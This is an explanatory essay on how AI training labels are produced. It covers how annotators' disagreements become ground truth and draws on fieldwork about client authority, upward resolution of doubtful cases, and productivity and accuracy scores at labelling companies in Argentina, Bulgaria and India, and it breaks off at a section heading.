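# Managerial control of data labelling and how annotators' disagreements become ground truth

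## How labelling is organised and what counts as ground truth

Data labelling is the work of attaching descriptions to text, images, sound or video so that developers can use them to train or test an AI system. For example, a social media company that wants software to find hateful comments needs thousands of comments that people have already sorted into "hateful" and "not hateful". Suppose one of them, posted under a video about rising rents, reads "You lot ruin every neighbourhood you move into". Whether it is hateful depends on who "you lot" are. The writer may mean students, wealthy buyers or immigrants, and a reader cannot tell which from the comment alone.

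### From a comment to a training label

The social media company is the client. It commissions the labels and writes, or at least approves, the guidelines, which are written instructions that list the labels and define when each applies. Annotators assign the labels. Often a labelling company or a labelling platform manages them for the client. A labelling company employs or contracts annotators, while a labelling platform is an online service that hands out tasks, usually to contractors, and manages them largely by software. Many projects add a reviewer, a more senior worker who checks annotators' labels and can correct or reject them.

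Suppose three annotators see the comment. Two choose "hateful". The third has watched the video, thinks the quarrel is about students, and chooses "not hateful". The reviewer finds that the guidelines protect nationality and religion but don't cover unclear targets, and asks the client. A manager there replies that a comment with an unclear target should count as hateful, and the reviewer records that label. Upward resolution means passing a doubtful case up the hierarchy like this instead of settling it among the annotators.

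The engineers may receive only a file with the comment in one column and "hateful" in the next. Nobody has to include the two-to-one split, the gap in the guidelines or the manager's reply. Training on this label makes the model more likely to output "hateful" for this comment and similar ones. If developers use the comment for testing instead, they count "not hateful" as an error, whatever the commenter meant. The label has become ground truth, meaning that developers treat it as correct when they train or test a model, however it was chosen.

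The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define ground truth as the value of the target variable for a particular labelled item, and add that the term does not imply a consistent match with the real-world value (*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, 2022). *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, likewise describes ground truth as the labels that people assume to be correct.

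### Employees and contractors

Annotators who work in-house at a labelling company typically have a wage, a shift and a team leader, and may stay on one client's project for weeks or months. They have time for training and someone to ask when the guidelines don't cover a case. But the person who answers their questions may also report on their speed and accuracy, and the company has its own incentive to satisfy the client, who can take the work elsewhere.

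A contractor on a platform may never deal with a manager. The software offers a task, records the answer and offers another. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a long-established platform, clients are called requesters and can withhold payment for work. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, note that guidelines for this kind of work are usually very short and often fit on the task screen, and that requesters can admit only workers who have had a certain percentage of their tasks accepted. A rejection can therefore lose a worker the fee and also make later work harder to get, because it lowers that percentage.

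The two arrangements overlap. Labelling companies also hire contractors, and a client may recruit annotators through a platform and then manage them closely. For example, Haber and colleagues (2023) recruited 14 annotators through Upwork for a multilingual dataset of online attacks, screened and trained them, and gave them extensive guidelines. The type of contract is therefore only a rough guide to an annotator's position. It matters more whether annotators can reach somebody with the power to change a label or a guideline, and what they might lose by trying.

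Either arrangement can use gold questions, which are tasks with answers fixed in advance. Managers mix them in with the ordinary work to score annotators. Klie and colleagues explain that experts often supply the answers. Managers can respond to a low score by retraining the annotator, having the batch relabelled or ending the job, and to a high score with a bonus or promotion to checking other people's work. Some projects have no fixed answers and score annotators by how far their labels are from the majority's. The annotator who thought the comment was about students would lose marks under that method, and also under a gold question whose fixed answer was "hateful".

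### Ways of settling a disagreement

The simplest method is the majority vote, which treats all annotators as equally reliable and makes the comment hateful by two to one. Statistical weighting uses all the labels to estimate how often each annotator confuses one label with another, and weights their votes accordingly, so a dissenter with a good record can outweigh two careless colleagues. Both are forms of aggregation, in which a rule or formula turns several labels into one.

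In adjudication, a designated person, such as a reviewer or the client, makes the decision. Published datasets often use it as a fallback. For *Swiss4Arg*, a collection of arguments in Switzerland's national languages, twelve annotators voted on each item and a designated adjudicator broke the 107 ties. *Swiss4Arg* (2026) also includes everyone's original labels so that others can inspect the disagreements. Adjudicators can have much wider powers. *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems with several images each, lets a senior expert make a "binding decision" to keep the annotator's version, adopt the checker's revision or rewrite the content entirely, in which case the ground truth can be an answer that no annotator gave.

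An adjudicator may also rely on something other than personal judgement, such as published sources. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) used two procedures to look for factual errors in medical answers. In one, a trained medical professional judged the passage. The other checked the passage against authoritative published sources, which an overruled annotator can consult to see why.

Annotators can discuss their disagreements before anyone decides the label. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutoring systems, pairs of annotators did this first, and a senior researcher gave the final label only if they still disagreed. Discussion can bring out information that would be lost in a vote. Had the third annotator been able to mention the students in the video, the other two might have changed their minds. Munir and colleagues cite work on conflict zones where disagreement over hate speech reached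 71 per cent and only deliberation among local experts could resolve it. If a reviewer takes part, though, an annotator may defer to the reviewer's seniority without being persuaded by the argument.

The remaining option is to keep the distribution of labels, here two-thirds "hateful" and one-third "not hateful". Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, points out that training on the annotators' split instead of a single label takes a one-line change in common software, and attributes the dominance of majority voting to platforms that developers built around single labels. The view that some disagreement is information worth keeping is called perspectivism.

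Dataset builders often don't report how they chose the final label, so it is hard to say how common each method is. Among roughly 200 publications where the question arose, Klie and colleagues found majority voting in 34 per cent, manual decisions by skilled annotators in 14 per cent and statistical weighting in about 1 per cent. They could not determine the method in 46 per cent. They call all of these methods "adjudication", but here the word means a designated person's decision. Instructions are also poorly reported. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Guidelines complete enough to repeat the work were available for 34.1 per cent of the tasks, and the papers mentioned annotator training for 18.7 per cent.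 These are research datasets, whose makers have to describe their methods to get published, a pressure that commercial clients don't face.

### Facts, rules and values

A superior's decision can improve a label or make it worse, depending on what the annotators had to decide. The comment about neighbourhoods can raise three different questions, and "wrong label" means something different for each.

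Some labelling questions, such as which language a comment is in, have a checkable answer. A label that does not match that answer is wrong, even if a majority of annotators, a reviewer or a client chose it. Such questions can still be hard. In Haber and colleagues' dataset of online attacks, all three annotators agreed on the language of 70.2 per cent of comments. All three gave different answers on 3.9 per cent, and the researchers settled these through expert annotation.

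Annotators who are asked "Does this comment break the client's policy on hate?" have to apply a stated rule, and a label is wrong if it misapplies that rule. A label can be wrong in this sense only if the rule covers the case. Before the manager replied, neither label was wrong, because the guidelines did not deal with unclear targets. The reply made one of them wrong from then on. Earlier labels for similar comments may also no longer fit, and Klie and colleagues advise that a change in guidelines may require project managers to review or discard work already done.

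Annotators who are asked whether a comment is offensive, and are given no rule for deciding, must make a value judgement. They can make mistakes, such as misreading the comment or pressing the wrong key, but holding an unpopular view is not a mistake. A label is also wrong if it misreports what the annotator thinks. For example, an annotator who finds the comment harmless but marks it offensive to protect their score has given a wrong label, even if every colleague agrees with it.

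Real tasks mix these questions. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, give the example of a painting of a bird, which an annotator might reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". They argue that whoever designs the task should say where the boundary between acceptable and mistaken answers lies. Sirotkina similarly separates disagreement that better categories, clearer images or more competent annotators would reduce from disagreement rooted in people's social and political identities, but places the two on a continuum.

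Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that clients should decide before work begins whether labels will reflect annotators' own values or a set of rules. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own beliefs, as in a survey, which is what a researcher needs to study how views of hate speech differ. In prescriptive annotation, they set their beliefs aside and apply the one specified in the guidelines, which is what a company needs to enforce a single content policy. Disagreement under prescriptive annotation is a fault to fix, either in someone's reading of the guidelines or in the guidelines themselves. Under descriptive annotation, it may be what the researcher wants to measure or it may be an error, and the labels alone do not show which.

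They illustrated the contrast by randomly dividing 60 annotators on Mechanical Turk into three groups of 20. All the groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. One group said whether they personally found each post hateful. Another said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question about criteria with only a short definition. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.20 for personal opinion, 0.78 with the detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition, so asking about criteria improved agreement only when the guidelines were detailed. Detailed guidelines do not always produce such high agreement. Haber and colleagues' annotators also worked prescriptively,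 with training and extensive guidelines, yet all three agreed on whether a comment was an attack in only 49.4 per cent of cases (kappa 0.314).

High agreement of this kind shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but not that they think the rule is right, and a client enforcing a policy does not need them to. The company in the example is entitled to decide that unclear targets count as hateful on its own service, just as a landlord may decide that "large dog" means a dog over 20 kilograms. But the landlord cannot decide what a particular dog weighs, and the company cannot decide what language a comment is in or whether immigrants who read it feel insulted, which it would have to ask them. When a client's manager overrules an annotator, the decision may be a legitimate completion of the rule, a factual claim that could be false, or a replacement of other people's values with the manager's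 own, and the label file does not distinguish between them.

A legitimate rule can still be a bad one. Röttger and colleagues say an advantage of prescriptive annotation is that outsiders can read the guidelines and object to the belief they contain, but this works only if outsiders have access to them. A whistleblower revealed the 300 pages of instructions for Facebook's moderators that Röttger and colleagues mention as an example.

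Facts and rules are also harder to separate than the example of the dog suggests. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented simple codes for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. They asked some participants only whether certain features were present, such as a high sugar content, and used the answers to work out whether the item broke the code. Other participants saw the code and judged directly whether the item broke it. The two methods should logically give the same result, but in all four settings people found fewer violations when they judged the rule itself, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. One explanation the researchers offer is that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm somebody. A client who asks only about features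 and works out the violations from the answers will therefore, even if nobody mislabels anything, get a stricter ground truth than if the same people had judged the violations directly.

Gold questions measure accuracy when the answer is a checkable fact, understanding of the client when it follows from a clear rule, and conformity with whoever set the answer when it is a value judgement. Fleisig and colleagues point to a partial remedy, which is to use only test items on which annotators could not reasonably disagree.

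### What the evidence has to establish

The concern is that managerial control over annotators affects the AI systems trained on the labelled data. Showing this requires separate evidence that control keeps annotators from objecting, that a superior's judgement becomes the recorded label, and that this label changes the trained model.

The claim that control limits objections is the hardest to test from the data, because an annotator who agrees with the client and one who has given up arguing produce the same label. Munir and colleagues conclude from their review that the threat of non-payment pushes workers in poorer countries to guess what the requester wants and suppress their own cultural judgement. Testing such a claim requires an independent record of what annotators thought before they complied, or a comparison in which the pressure changes and the items stay the same.

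To show that a superior's judgement becomes the label, a researcher has to trace who decided, how often, and on which kind of question. A senior person with the final say may seldom use it. In the stage of *SafeTutors* where three workers voted on each item, the senior researcher had to settle 152 of 3,600 cases (4.2 per cent). A researcher can learn little from this share about labels that a client has shaped beforehand, through the guidelines and gold questions, because those cases never come up as disagreements.

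Measuring the effect on the model requires experiments that train systems on different labels for the same items and compare their behaviour. Balagopalan and colleagues did this and found that models trained on the feature-based labels wrongly reported violations more often. Their participants had no manager, however, and studies of annotators under pressure seldom test models trained on the resulting labels. Evidence for one step between managerial pressure and model behaviour does not establish the others. For example, annotators may keep quiet when the client is right, and a client may overrule them on too few items to alter what the model learns.

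## Fieldwork on who decides what a label should be

A finished label file does not show who settled a doubtful case, so researchers have to watch people work or ask them about it. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) did both for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, spending several weeks in 2019 at two companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, where annotators labelled images for computer vision. Earlier research had mostly traced biased labels to annotators' personal views, and Miceli and colleagues thought this overlooked the people above them. They concluded that clients choose the categories, that doubts go up to the client, and that annotators mostly regard both as normal.

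### Two companies and 24 interviews

Both were "impact sourcing" companies, which recruit people from poor or vulnerable groups and sell their labelling at low prices. The Buenos Aires company employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them the legal minimum of 1.70 US dollars an hour. In Sofia, three salaried staff ran ten projects with a pool of about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East. Most of the freelancers worked from home and earned a fee per picture.

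The researchers chose such places partly because they expected a clear chain of command to make it easier to trace a decision to a person than on a platform. They also expected tensions over power to be more visible where the workers were vulnerable, and companies of this kind were the most willing to give them access. The two sites are therefore well suited to studying how a hierarchy decides labels, but they can't show how hierarchical the industry is as a whole.

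The researchers watched the work, sometimes joined in, and held 24 interviews. Some were with managers at larger labelling companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and with staff at a Berlin company that commissions labelled images. In Buenos Aires, only two of the six interviewees did annotation, and both also had a more senior role. The eight interviewees who worked only as annotators were all in Sofia. Their company's founder had proposed them, and most spoke limited English, the language of the interviews. The researchers acknowledge that some oversimplified what they meant and often could not answer in depth. This matters because the study's main finding is that annotators thought the labels were obvious.

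### Car damage, a petrol station and faces

A Spanish client of the Sofia company sent photographs of damaged cars. For each picture, an annotator chose the damaged part from a list, outlined the damage, and classified its type and severity. The client supplied the software and a document with step-by-step instructions and examples, but the founder, whom the researchers call Eva, explained that two people can still differ over where a scratch runs and how serious it is.

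Five annotators did the work from home. Ali, who managed the project, reviewed their pictures every day and answered questions on Slack. If the outlines were poor or the annotators were visibly inconsistent, he called them into the office and worked with them for a few hours. Eva valued these "alignment meetings" because they standardised everyone's understanding. A high score for inter-annotator agreement after these meetings shows that the meetings worked, but reveals little about how easy the damage was to judge.

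Ali ran the project without knowing what the labels were for. Eva believed, but wasn't certain, that the client was building an app for reporting damage to insurers. Ali had not asked, because clients' instructions normally contained all he needed. He could apply the client's rule, but he could not have warned the client if it was wrong for the product. If the app had to estimate repair costs, for example, someone who knew this might have questioned a scale that ranked a long scratch above a small crack in a headlamp.

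In Buenos Aires the researchers watched a team that had to devise its own categories. A large local corporation had given several labelling companies the same trial job and planned to hire whichever did best. The job was to count the vehicles driving into a petrol station and sort them by type. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst began with the first hour of video. Some of them soon lost count, so the team leader suggested choosing the categories first, and they agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. Annotators then proposed adding pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and the team leader and quality analyst approved. The team still had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category.

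The freedom made the team uneasy. Elisabeth, the reviewer, said the team was not used to such ambiguity. Nati, the quality analyst, said they were trying to guess what the client would value most. Miceli and colleagues argue that this shows how far a client's authority extends, because even without instructions the team asked "what would the client want?" instead of "what is contained in this data?"

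The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, because nobody can tell from the video whether an SUV should count as a car. That depends on what the count is for. A petrol station planning the width of its bays would group vehicles by size, and one planning its diesel orders would group them by fuel. Anyone who wants useful categories has to consider the client's purpose, and this team was also competing for a contract. The weakness of the arrangement was that the team had to guess that purpose.

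To save time, each annotator counted only one category. Nati worried about checking accuracy with one person per category and too few reviewers, and said the client would not pay for cross-checking. Dividing the work this way also hides disagreement. If the annotators counting cars and SUVs both counted the same vehicle, it would appear twice in the totals, and nobody would see that they had classified it differently.

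The third project, also in Sofia, required annotators to make judgements about people. A local company wanted labelled photographs for face recognition on mobile phones, and sent a collection of selfies, family groups and similar pictures with a short emailed instruction. Annotators had to draw a box around each face, label the person's sex as male or female, and choose an age group, the oldest being "old man or old woman" for people over 65. The choices for ethnicity were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". Annotators also added five keywords of their own to each image.

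The list included no group from the Middle East, although about 98 per cent of the company's workers were refugees from there. The email also didn't explain how to tell a Korean face from a Japanese one, or someone of 63 from someone of 66. Ali was surprised when the researcher kept asking how annotators managed this. "Everything is clear!" he said, zooming in on the skin around a person's eyes, apparently to point out wrinkles the researcher could hardly see. He added that nobody on the project had asked him any questions. But it is often impossible to tell a person's age to within a few years from a photograph, wherever the client sets the boundaries between age groups.

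Eva described the project as one of the most "controversial" in the company's portfolio. She thought it important to raise moral questions about such work, but expected that clients would not spend time or money on them. She said that if an annotator was unsure of a label, the company would ask the client and usually follow the client's interpretation. Anna, an intern who was assessing the company's social impact, suspected that clients preferred suppliers who did not ask too many questions. She also thought that some staff lacked the vocabulary to explain the nuances of race and gender to the refugees, and she had never heard a refugee ask about them. Eva was therefore the person best placed to object, but she also had to keep the client.

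### How a doubtful case travels upward

Elisabeth described the usual route for a question in Buenos Aires. An annotator who is unsure asks the reviewer. If the reviewer cannot answer, the question goes to the team leader, then to the quality analyst and finally to a contact at the client's company, who makes the final decision. In Sofia the route was shorter, from annotator to Ali, then Eva, then the client. Miceli and colleagues found that both companies relied more on passing questions upward than on having annotators discuss them or on comparing their separate labels.

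Many questions need not reach the client, since anyone along the route can answer them. But a team leader who answers one is partly predicting what the client would say. When the researchers asked what quality meant, people at both companies and the managers they interviewed elsewhere said, in one form or another, that it meant doing what the client expects. A client can therefore influence the labels for cases that nobody at the client's company has seen. If the team leader predicts wrongly, the label reflects the team leader's view, even though everyone takes it for the client's.

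Large projects can have more levels. Some corporations send the same data to several labelling companies and compare the results, and important clients often hire consultants to evaluate the work. Labelling companies that are short of staff subcontract parts of the work. Miceli and colleagues found that nobody recorded who had made a decision or why. If a client later finds a strange label, it may be impossible to tell whether the cause was an annotator's mistake, a team leader's guess or the client's own instruction.

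An annotator also has to feel unsure before a question can reach the client. The annotators labelling car damage asked Ali questions throughout the project. Those labelling faces asked him nothing, although their categories were much more disputable, so the client never had a doubtful case to settle.

### Why the client's answer seems natural

Miceli and colleagues use the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of *symbolic power* to explain why annotators so rarely questioned the labels. Symbolic power is the authority to impose meanings that other people accept as legitimate and natural. Bourdieu calls these meanings arbitrary in the sense that somebody with particular interests chose them and could have chosen differently. The power depends on people overlooking this choice.

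The researchers argue that both the categories and the client's authority come to seem natural in labelling. Sorting faces into seven ethnicities looks like simple description. The client's authority seems natural partly because workers assume that people higher up know better and partly because the client is paying. Each makes the other harder to question; an annotator who finds the list of ethnicities odd may suppose that the client has a good reason for it, and one who distrusts the client may still not think to question a list that looks like plain fact.

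The best evidence that workers accept the client's authority comes from Elisabeth, who was entirely sure of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client corrected it. She decided that she had "been wrong all along" and that the correction had put the team back on track, not that the client saw things differently or had written unclear instructions. Her story is more informative than the many remarks that labels were self-evident, because she gave up a definite view of her own. But if the dispute was about what the client's rule meant, she may simply have learned the rule.

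Other findings in the same study have a simpler explanation, because annotators usually agreed with the labels they had to apply. Several people at both companies said clear instructions, a simple platform and fewer categories made the work easier. Annotators tended to feel overwhelmed without them. The researchers accept that hierarchy guided workers as well as constraining them. Much of the work also involved doors, tyres and buses, which annotators and clients seldom have reason to disagree about.

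It is hard to see what annotators could have said that would count against the theory, since objecting to a label would be read as resisting an imposition and accepting it as a sign that the imposition had worked. To test the theory, the researchers could have asked the Sofia annotators to describe the faces in their own words and language before seeing the client's categories, and then compared the descriptions with the seven ethnicities. A close match would have weakened the claim that the client imposed its view. The researchers relied instead on short answers about a paying client, given to a visitor in a second language, which are a poor substitute for that comparison.

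The researchers' own notes could also be interpreted in more than one way. Besides top-down imposition, their codes (the headings under which they sorted their notes and interviews) included struggles over meaning, moments of subversion by annotators, and agreements that teams reached democratically. They chose "imposition of meaning" as the concept that connected the material, and they say that such choices are interpretive. Someone else might have given more weight to coordination. But the researchers had expected to find tension, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate how calmly annotators accepted the labels.

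If that calm was genuine, some annotators may keep quiet because they have no objections, rather than because they are afraid of losing work. A complaints channel would not have drawn complaints from the annotators who labelled the faces if they really did find the categories obvious.

### An argument about grass and gravel

Annotators in India were more critical. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 of them between December 2020 and July 2021. They also interviewed 10 people who managed annotation in several countries and 12 practitioners, mostly engineers, whose AI work relied on labelled data. All the annotators had degrees in engineering or technology. Most labelled images and video for self-driving cars, and more than half had seen the job as a first step towards becoming an AI engineer.

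Their companies typically checked work at three levels. A quality analyst, usually one for every four or five annotators, went through each file. A senior analyst or team leader then checked a random sample, and a project manager made the final check before delivery. Questions went up in a similar way, and only those that annotators, analysts and team leaders couldn't resolve reached clients. The project leader then passed the answers back down.

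One annotator told the researchers about a project to label the grass beside roads. The client rejected the work because the team had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction missing from the original guidelines. The annotator thought this was difficult, because the images covered all seasons and the two were easier to tell apart in summer. He also thought it was sometimes pointless, because a self-driving car keeps at least 30 centimetres from any object it detects and so would not go near grass or gravel behind a roadside fence. The people who heard his feedback dismissed it as laziness.

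A client may add a distinction after seeing the first results, but it is odd to treat work that followed the old guidelines as faulty. Engineers could have checked the annotator's objection, since it concerned how the car behaves, and calling him lazy did not answer his point about the fence. He did stand to gain from dropping the distinction, because it took time and he had a daily target to meet. The client may have had a good reason for wanting it, such as plans to use the images for another vehicle, and only the annotator's account is on record.

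Another annotator explained that objects fitting none of the client's categories went into a category called "no class". The annotator said this did not make the label right, because the criteria were "up to their liking", meaning the client's. This is close to what Bourdieu means by arbitrary, yet the annotator still applied the label. People can evidently comply with a category while seeing that somebody chose it, so acceptance of the kind found in Sofia is only one possible reason to comply. Wang and colleagues still found that annotators rarely questioned the power of clients and managers, and they agree with Miceli and colleagues that labelling is an exercise of organisational power.

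Only one of the 25 annotators described a suggestion that a client adopted. He had proposed adding a magnifying-glass icon to the client's software to make small images easier to enlarge. The change did not challenge any of the client's labels.

Clients may never hear the more awkward suggestions. The practitioners had no direct channel to the annotators and knew little about who they were, how companies trained them or how they did the work. Two of the 12 thought contact with annotators was unnecessary, but more than two said that knowing how people produced the data would improve its quality. Workers discussed problems in chat services, often with screenshots, so these exchanges stayed separate from the labels.

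### Where the instructions are silent

Clients cannot foresee every case, and annotators do not refer every gap in the instructions to their managers. In *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) studied how workers handle these gaps. They interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing companies who collected and labelled images involving identity, such as demographic categories or items of clothing. They found that workers' decisions were influenced by their *positionality*, meaning how their background and place in society affect what they see. When clients' instructions did not explicitly address positionality, the unintended results included social biases.

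The face project in Sofia fits both this account and that of Miceli and colleagues, who criticised the view that blames annotators for biased labels. The client decided that there were seven ethnicities, but the email did not say how to recognise them. Nobody asked, so the annotators had to rely on their own ideas of what Korean or Latino people look like. The five free keywords left even more to their judgement. In such a project the client decides which answers are possible, and the annotators' backgrounds affect which ones they choose.

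Upward resolution does little about this, because it deals only with the gaps that annotators notice. An annotator who cannot tell whether a vehicle is a van or a truck knows to ask. But one who has always called a long tunic a dress may label it a dress without hesitating, while a colleague from another country just as confidently calls it a shirt. If only one of them sees the picture, or if both come from the same place, nobody will discover that the guidelines should have covered tunics.

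One remedy is to have annotators from different backgrounds label the same items, so that gaps in the guidelines show up as disagreements. In *A hunt for the Snark*, Kapania, Taylor and Wang (2023) used 16 interviews and a survey of 44 practitioners to investigate why AI teams seldom plan for this. The practitioners had a nuanced understanding of annotator diversity but rarely designed their data collection around it. One of the practical barriers they cited was that labelling companies chose the annotators, and practitioners could not see how. Wang and colleagues also heard from clients who had little idea who was labelling their data.

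A team that wants a single answer for every item can have another reason to resist diversity. More varied annotators are likely to disagree more often on questions of identity, and someone has to spend time resolving each disagreement. If a reviewer or an alignment meeting then leads everyone to adopt the client's view, the client has paid for different perspectives and discarded them. Hiring more widely would help only if the team also used the disagreements, at least to find out where its guidelines were unclear.

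### How common the pattern is

The managers in Iraq, Kenya and India, and the staff in Berlin, told Miceli and colleagues that several levels of checking were normal at other labelling companies too. They were in a good position to know this, but less able to judge whether annotators elsewhere take the client's categories for granted.

The interviews in India strengthen the evidence about the chain of command, because different researchers found a similar one among better-educated workers, mostly at ordinary commercial companies. However, those workers came through a recruitment agency, and most served the car industry. The pandemic also prevented Wang and colleagues from watching the work, so their account of how people passed questions on depends on what those people remembered and chose to tell them. Both studies predate ChatGPT and deal mainly with images. Choosing the better of two chatbot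 answers usually takes more personal judgement than outlining a dent in a photo, and workers may raise doubts about it in a different way.

Neither study counted how many doubtful cases reached a client or how many labels changed as a result. The number could be small even where the client's influence is large. Suppose annotators label 10,000 images and ask about 200, and the client overrules their first judgement on 100. The client's rulings have changed 1 per cent of the labels, but its instructions may have influenced all 10,000. Observers can see both kinds of influence but cannot measure either without the annotators' first answers, the messages that followed and the final file. Clients are often reluctant to release such material. The client in the damaged-car project asked Miceli and colleagues not to publish further details of its labels, which it regarded as a strategic advantage.

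### The case for the client's authority

Clients have a good claim to decide what the labels mean. They know what the product is meant to do, which was one reason annotators and managers at the two companies deferred to them. In some projects the client had also collected the images, as Eva mentioned about satellite pictures. A client may know when and where each picture was taken and what was on the ground, while an annotator may be unable to tell whether a brown rectangle is a ploughed field or a building site.

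A client can also keep labels consistent. If five annotators each use their own scale for the severity of damage, a model has no stable scale to learn. The annotators could agree on one, but people who join the project a month later or work for another labelling company would need to use it too, and often only the client is in touch with everyone.

The company that builds a self-driving system also has good reason to insist on its own specification, because passengers and regulators will hold it responsible if the car mistakes soft ground for a firm surface. The annotator may have left the job long before then, since managers told Wang and colleagues that annotators typically stayed for 12 to 18 months.

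These are good reasons for clients to set the rules, and Miceli and colleagues are concerned about standardisation guided only by profit, not standardisation itself. But if clients have authority because they understand the product, they should explain it to the annotators. If Ali had known about the insurance app, he could have looked for mistakes that mattered to it. The annotator in India did reason about the product, which made him more useful to the client, even if he turned out to be wrong about the gravel.

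A client that accepts responsibility for its data also needs to know who made the decisions behind it. Miceli and colleagues propose documenting whose product the labels serve, whose reasoning shaped the categories, who resolved discrepancies and who judged whether labels were correct. They want each client to keep its instructions and a description of how annotators and managers settled ambiguities. They expect some companies to resist because this documentation takes time and could expose trade secrets.

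The record for the road images could have been short, with the original guidelines, the client's later demand to separate dry grass from gravel, and the annotator's point about the fence. The client could still have insisted on the distinction, but its engineers could have considered the annotator's argument first.

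## Fieldwork on how targets and error scores affect labels

The annotator in India who objected to separating dry grass from gravel had a daily target, and he could not label while he argued. Wang and colleagues had to rely on interviews to learn about such pressures, but Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023), a team that also included Wang, watched the work itself at two labelling centres in smaller Indian cities and towns. They found that managers tried to quantify almost everything, and that annotators had reason to avoid difficult items because a wrong answer would damage their scores.

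Chandhiramowuli made four week-long visits between June and August 2022 and spent 160 hours observing eight teams. She sat beside annotators, attended training and team meetings, and talked with 30 annotators, 8 team leaders and 7 managers at their desks, over lunch and on the bus to work. She spoke the local languages and had done annotation herself, which gave her an advantage over researchers who had interviewed refugees in limited English. However, the nine long interviews she recorded were all with senior team leaders and managers, so annotators' views come mainly from her field notes. Senior managers also helped choose the five projects she followed, and they had little reason to offer their most troubled ones.

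### From an hourly count to a score out of four

Most projects at the two centres used an hourly tracker, usually a shared spreadsheet in which annotators entered the number of tasks they had finished. Team leaders called out when each hour had passed. In one typical announcement, annotators had to complete at least 25 tasks an hour and could leave for lunch only if they had.

This did not suit a project that supported shops without tills, where cameras and sensors track what customers pick up and software bills them as they leave. Annotators in India stepped in when the software's results were uncertain. They might receive 6 tasks in one hour and 20 in the next, depending on how busy the shops were, so the centre measured average handling time instead. This is the average time an annotator spends on each task of a given type, such as matching images of shoppers. A daily report showed each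 person's average in green if it met a baseline agreed with the client and in red if it did not.

Managers also kept an error log. Whenever a reviewer changed a label during a quality check, the original label went into the log as the annotator's error. The centres converted these errors into an accuracy rate. If a reviewer changed 10 of 200 labels, for example, the annotator's accuracy would be 95 per cent.

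All these figures fed into a performance score from 1 to 4, made up of productivity, accuracy and "goodwill". To judge goodwill, managers considered how compliant the annotator was, whether they volunteered for tasks and supported teammates, how often they asked for time off, and how "flexible" they were. Managers reduced these judgements, which could be complicated or contradictory, to one number.

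### Why a correction counts as an error

The log has no separate entry for reviewer errors, so the accuracy rate measures how often the reviewer left the annotator's label unchanged. Suppose the reviewer was mistaken about 4 of the 10 labels in the example. The annotator was then right about 194 of the 200 items, or 97 per cent, but the record still shows 95 per cent.

The difference may be small when the question has a checkable answer, such as whether a shopper left with an apple, and the reviewer has time to replay the video. It matters more when the guidelines allow two reasonable answers. An annotator who thought carefully about the rule and disagreed with the reviewer gets the same mark as one who pressed the wrong key. Disagreeing with a superior therefore always counts as poor performance, however good the annotator's reasons are.

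An annotator who wants to contest a reviewer's change has to stop other work, which lowers their hourly count. If the reviewer is not persuaded, the error stays in the log, and the annotator may also worry about seeming less compliant. It is easier to learn what the reviewer prefers and choose that next time, even if the annotator doesn't believe it is right.

These incentives follow from how the centres calculated the scores, but Chandhiramowuli and colleagues do not report a case in which an annotator lost goodwill marks for objecting, or say how much weight goodwill carried. "Compliant" may have referred mostly to schedules and security rules, and a manager might have seen a good question about the guidelines as a sign of initiative.

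### Fifty tasks an hour, or seventy

Managers set targets through a trial they called benchmarking. Annotators worked on a new dataset for about an hour, and the manager proposed their average output to the client as the target. Production could start only when the client agreed.

In a mapping project, the team found that 50 tasks an hour was realistic. The client wanted 60 to 70, and said it had worked through some samples itself. An annotator has 72 seconds per task at 50 an hour but only about 51 seconds at 70, which leaves less time to look at an unclear image twice. Raghu, the senior team leader who dealt with the client, described this as one of the pressures of the job. The study does not record which figure the two sides settled on.

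Clients had some reason to question the centres' figures. If the target is low, a client who pays for a fixed number of people gets less work for the same money, and one client argued that a new batch should go faster because the task had changed. But the trial probably overstated what people could do, because it measured them while they were fresh. Kantha, a senior manager at the company's headquarters, complained that clients did not acknowledge the effect of repeating the same task every day.

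The managers who negotiated on the annotators' behalf also wanted clients to send more work, and a dispute over targets could spoil their chances. One centre had started with five people on a large corporation's project in 2012 and had more than 1,500 working for the same client ten years later. The other centre checked every task for the shops at its own expense. A manager there hoped that the resulting 99.5 per cent accuracy would persuade the client to pay for reviewers. High accuracy rates were thus part of the sales pitch, which gave managers a further reason to press annotators to avoid recorded errors.

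According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of interviews by Wang and colleagues, team leaders or project managers set annotators' targets based on experience or average completion rates. They could raise the targets over time, and they expected annotators to meet them without negotiation.

### Skipping a doubtful match

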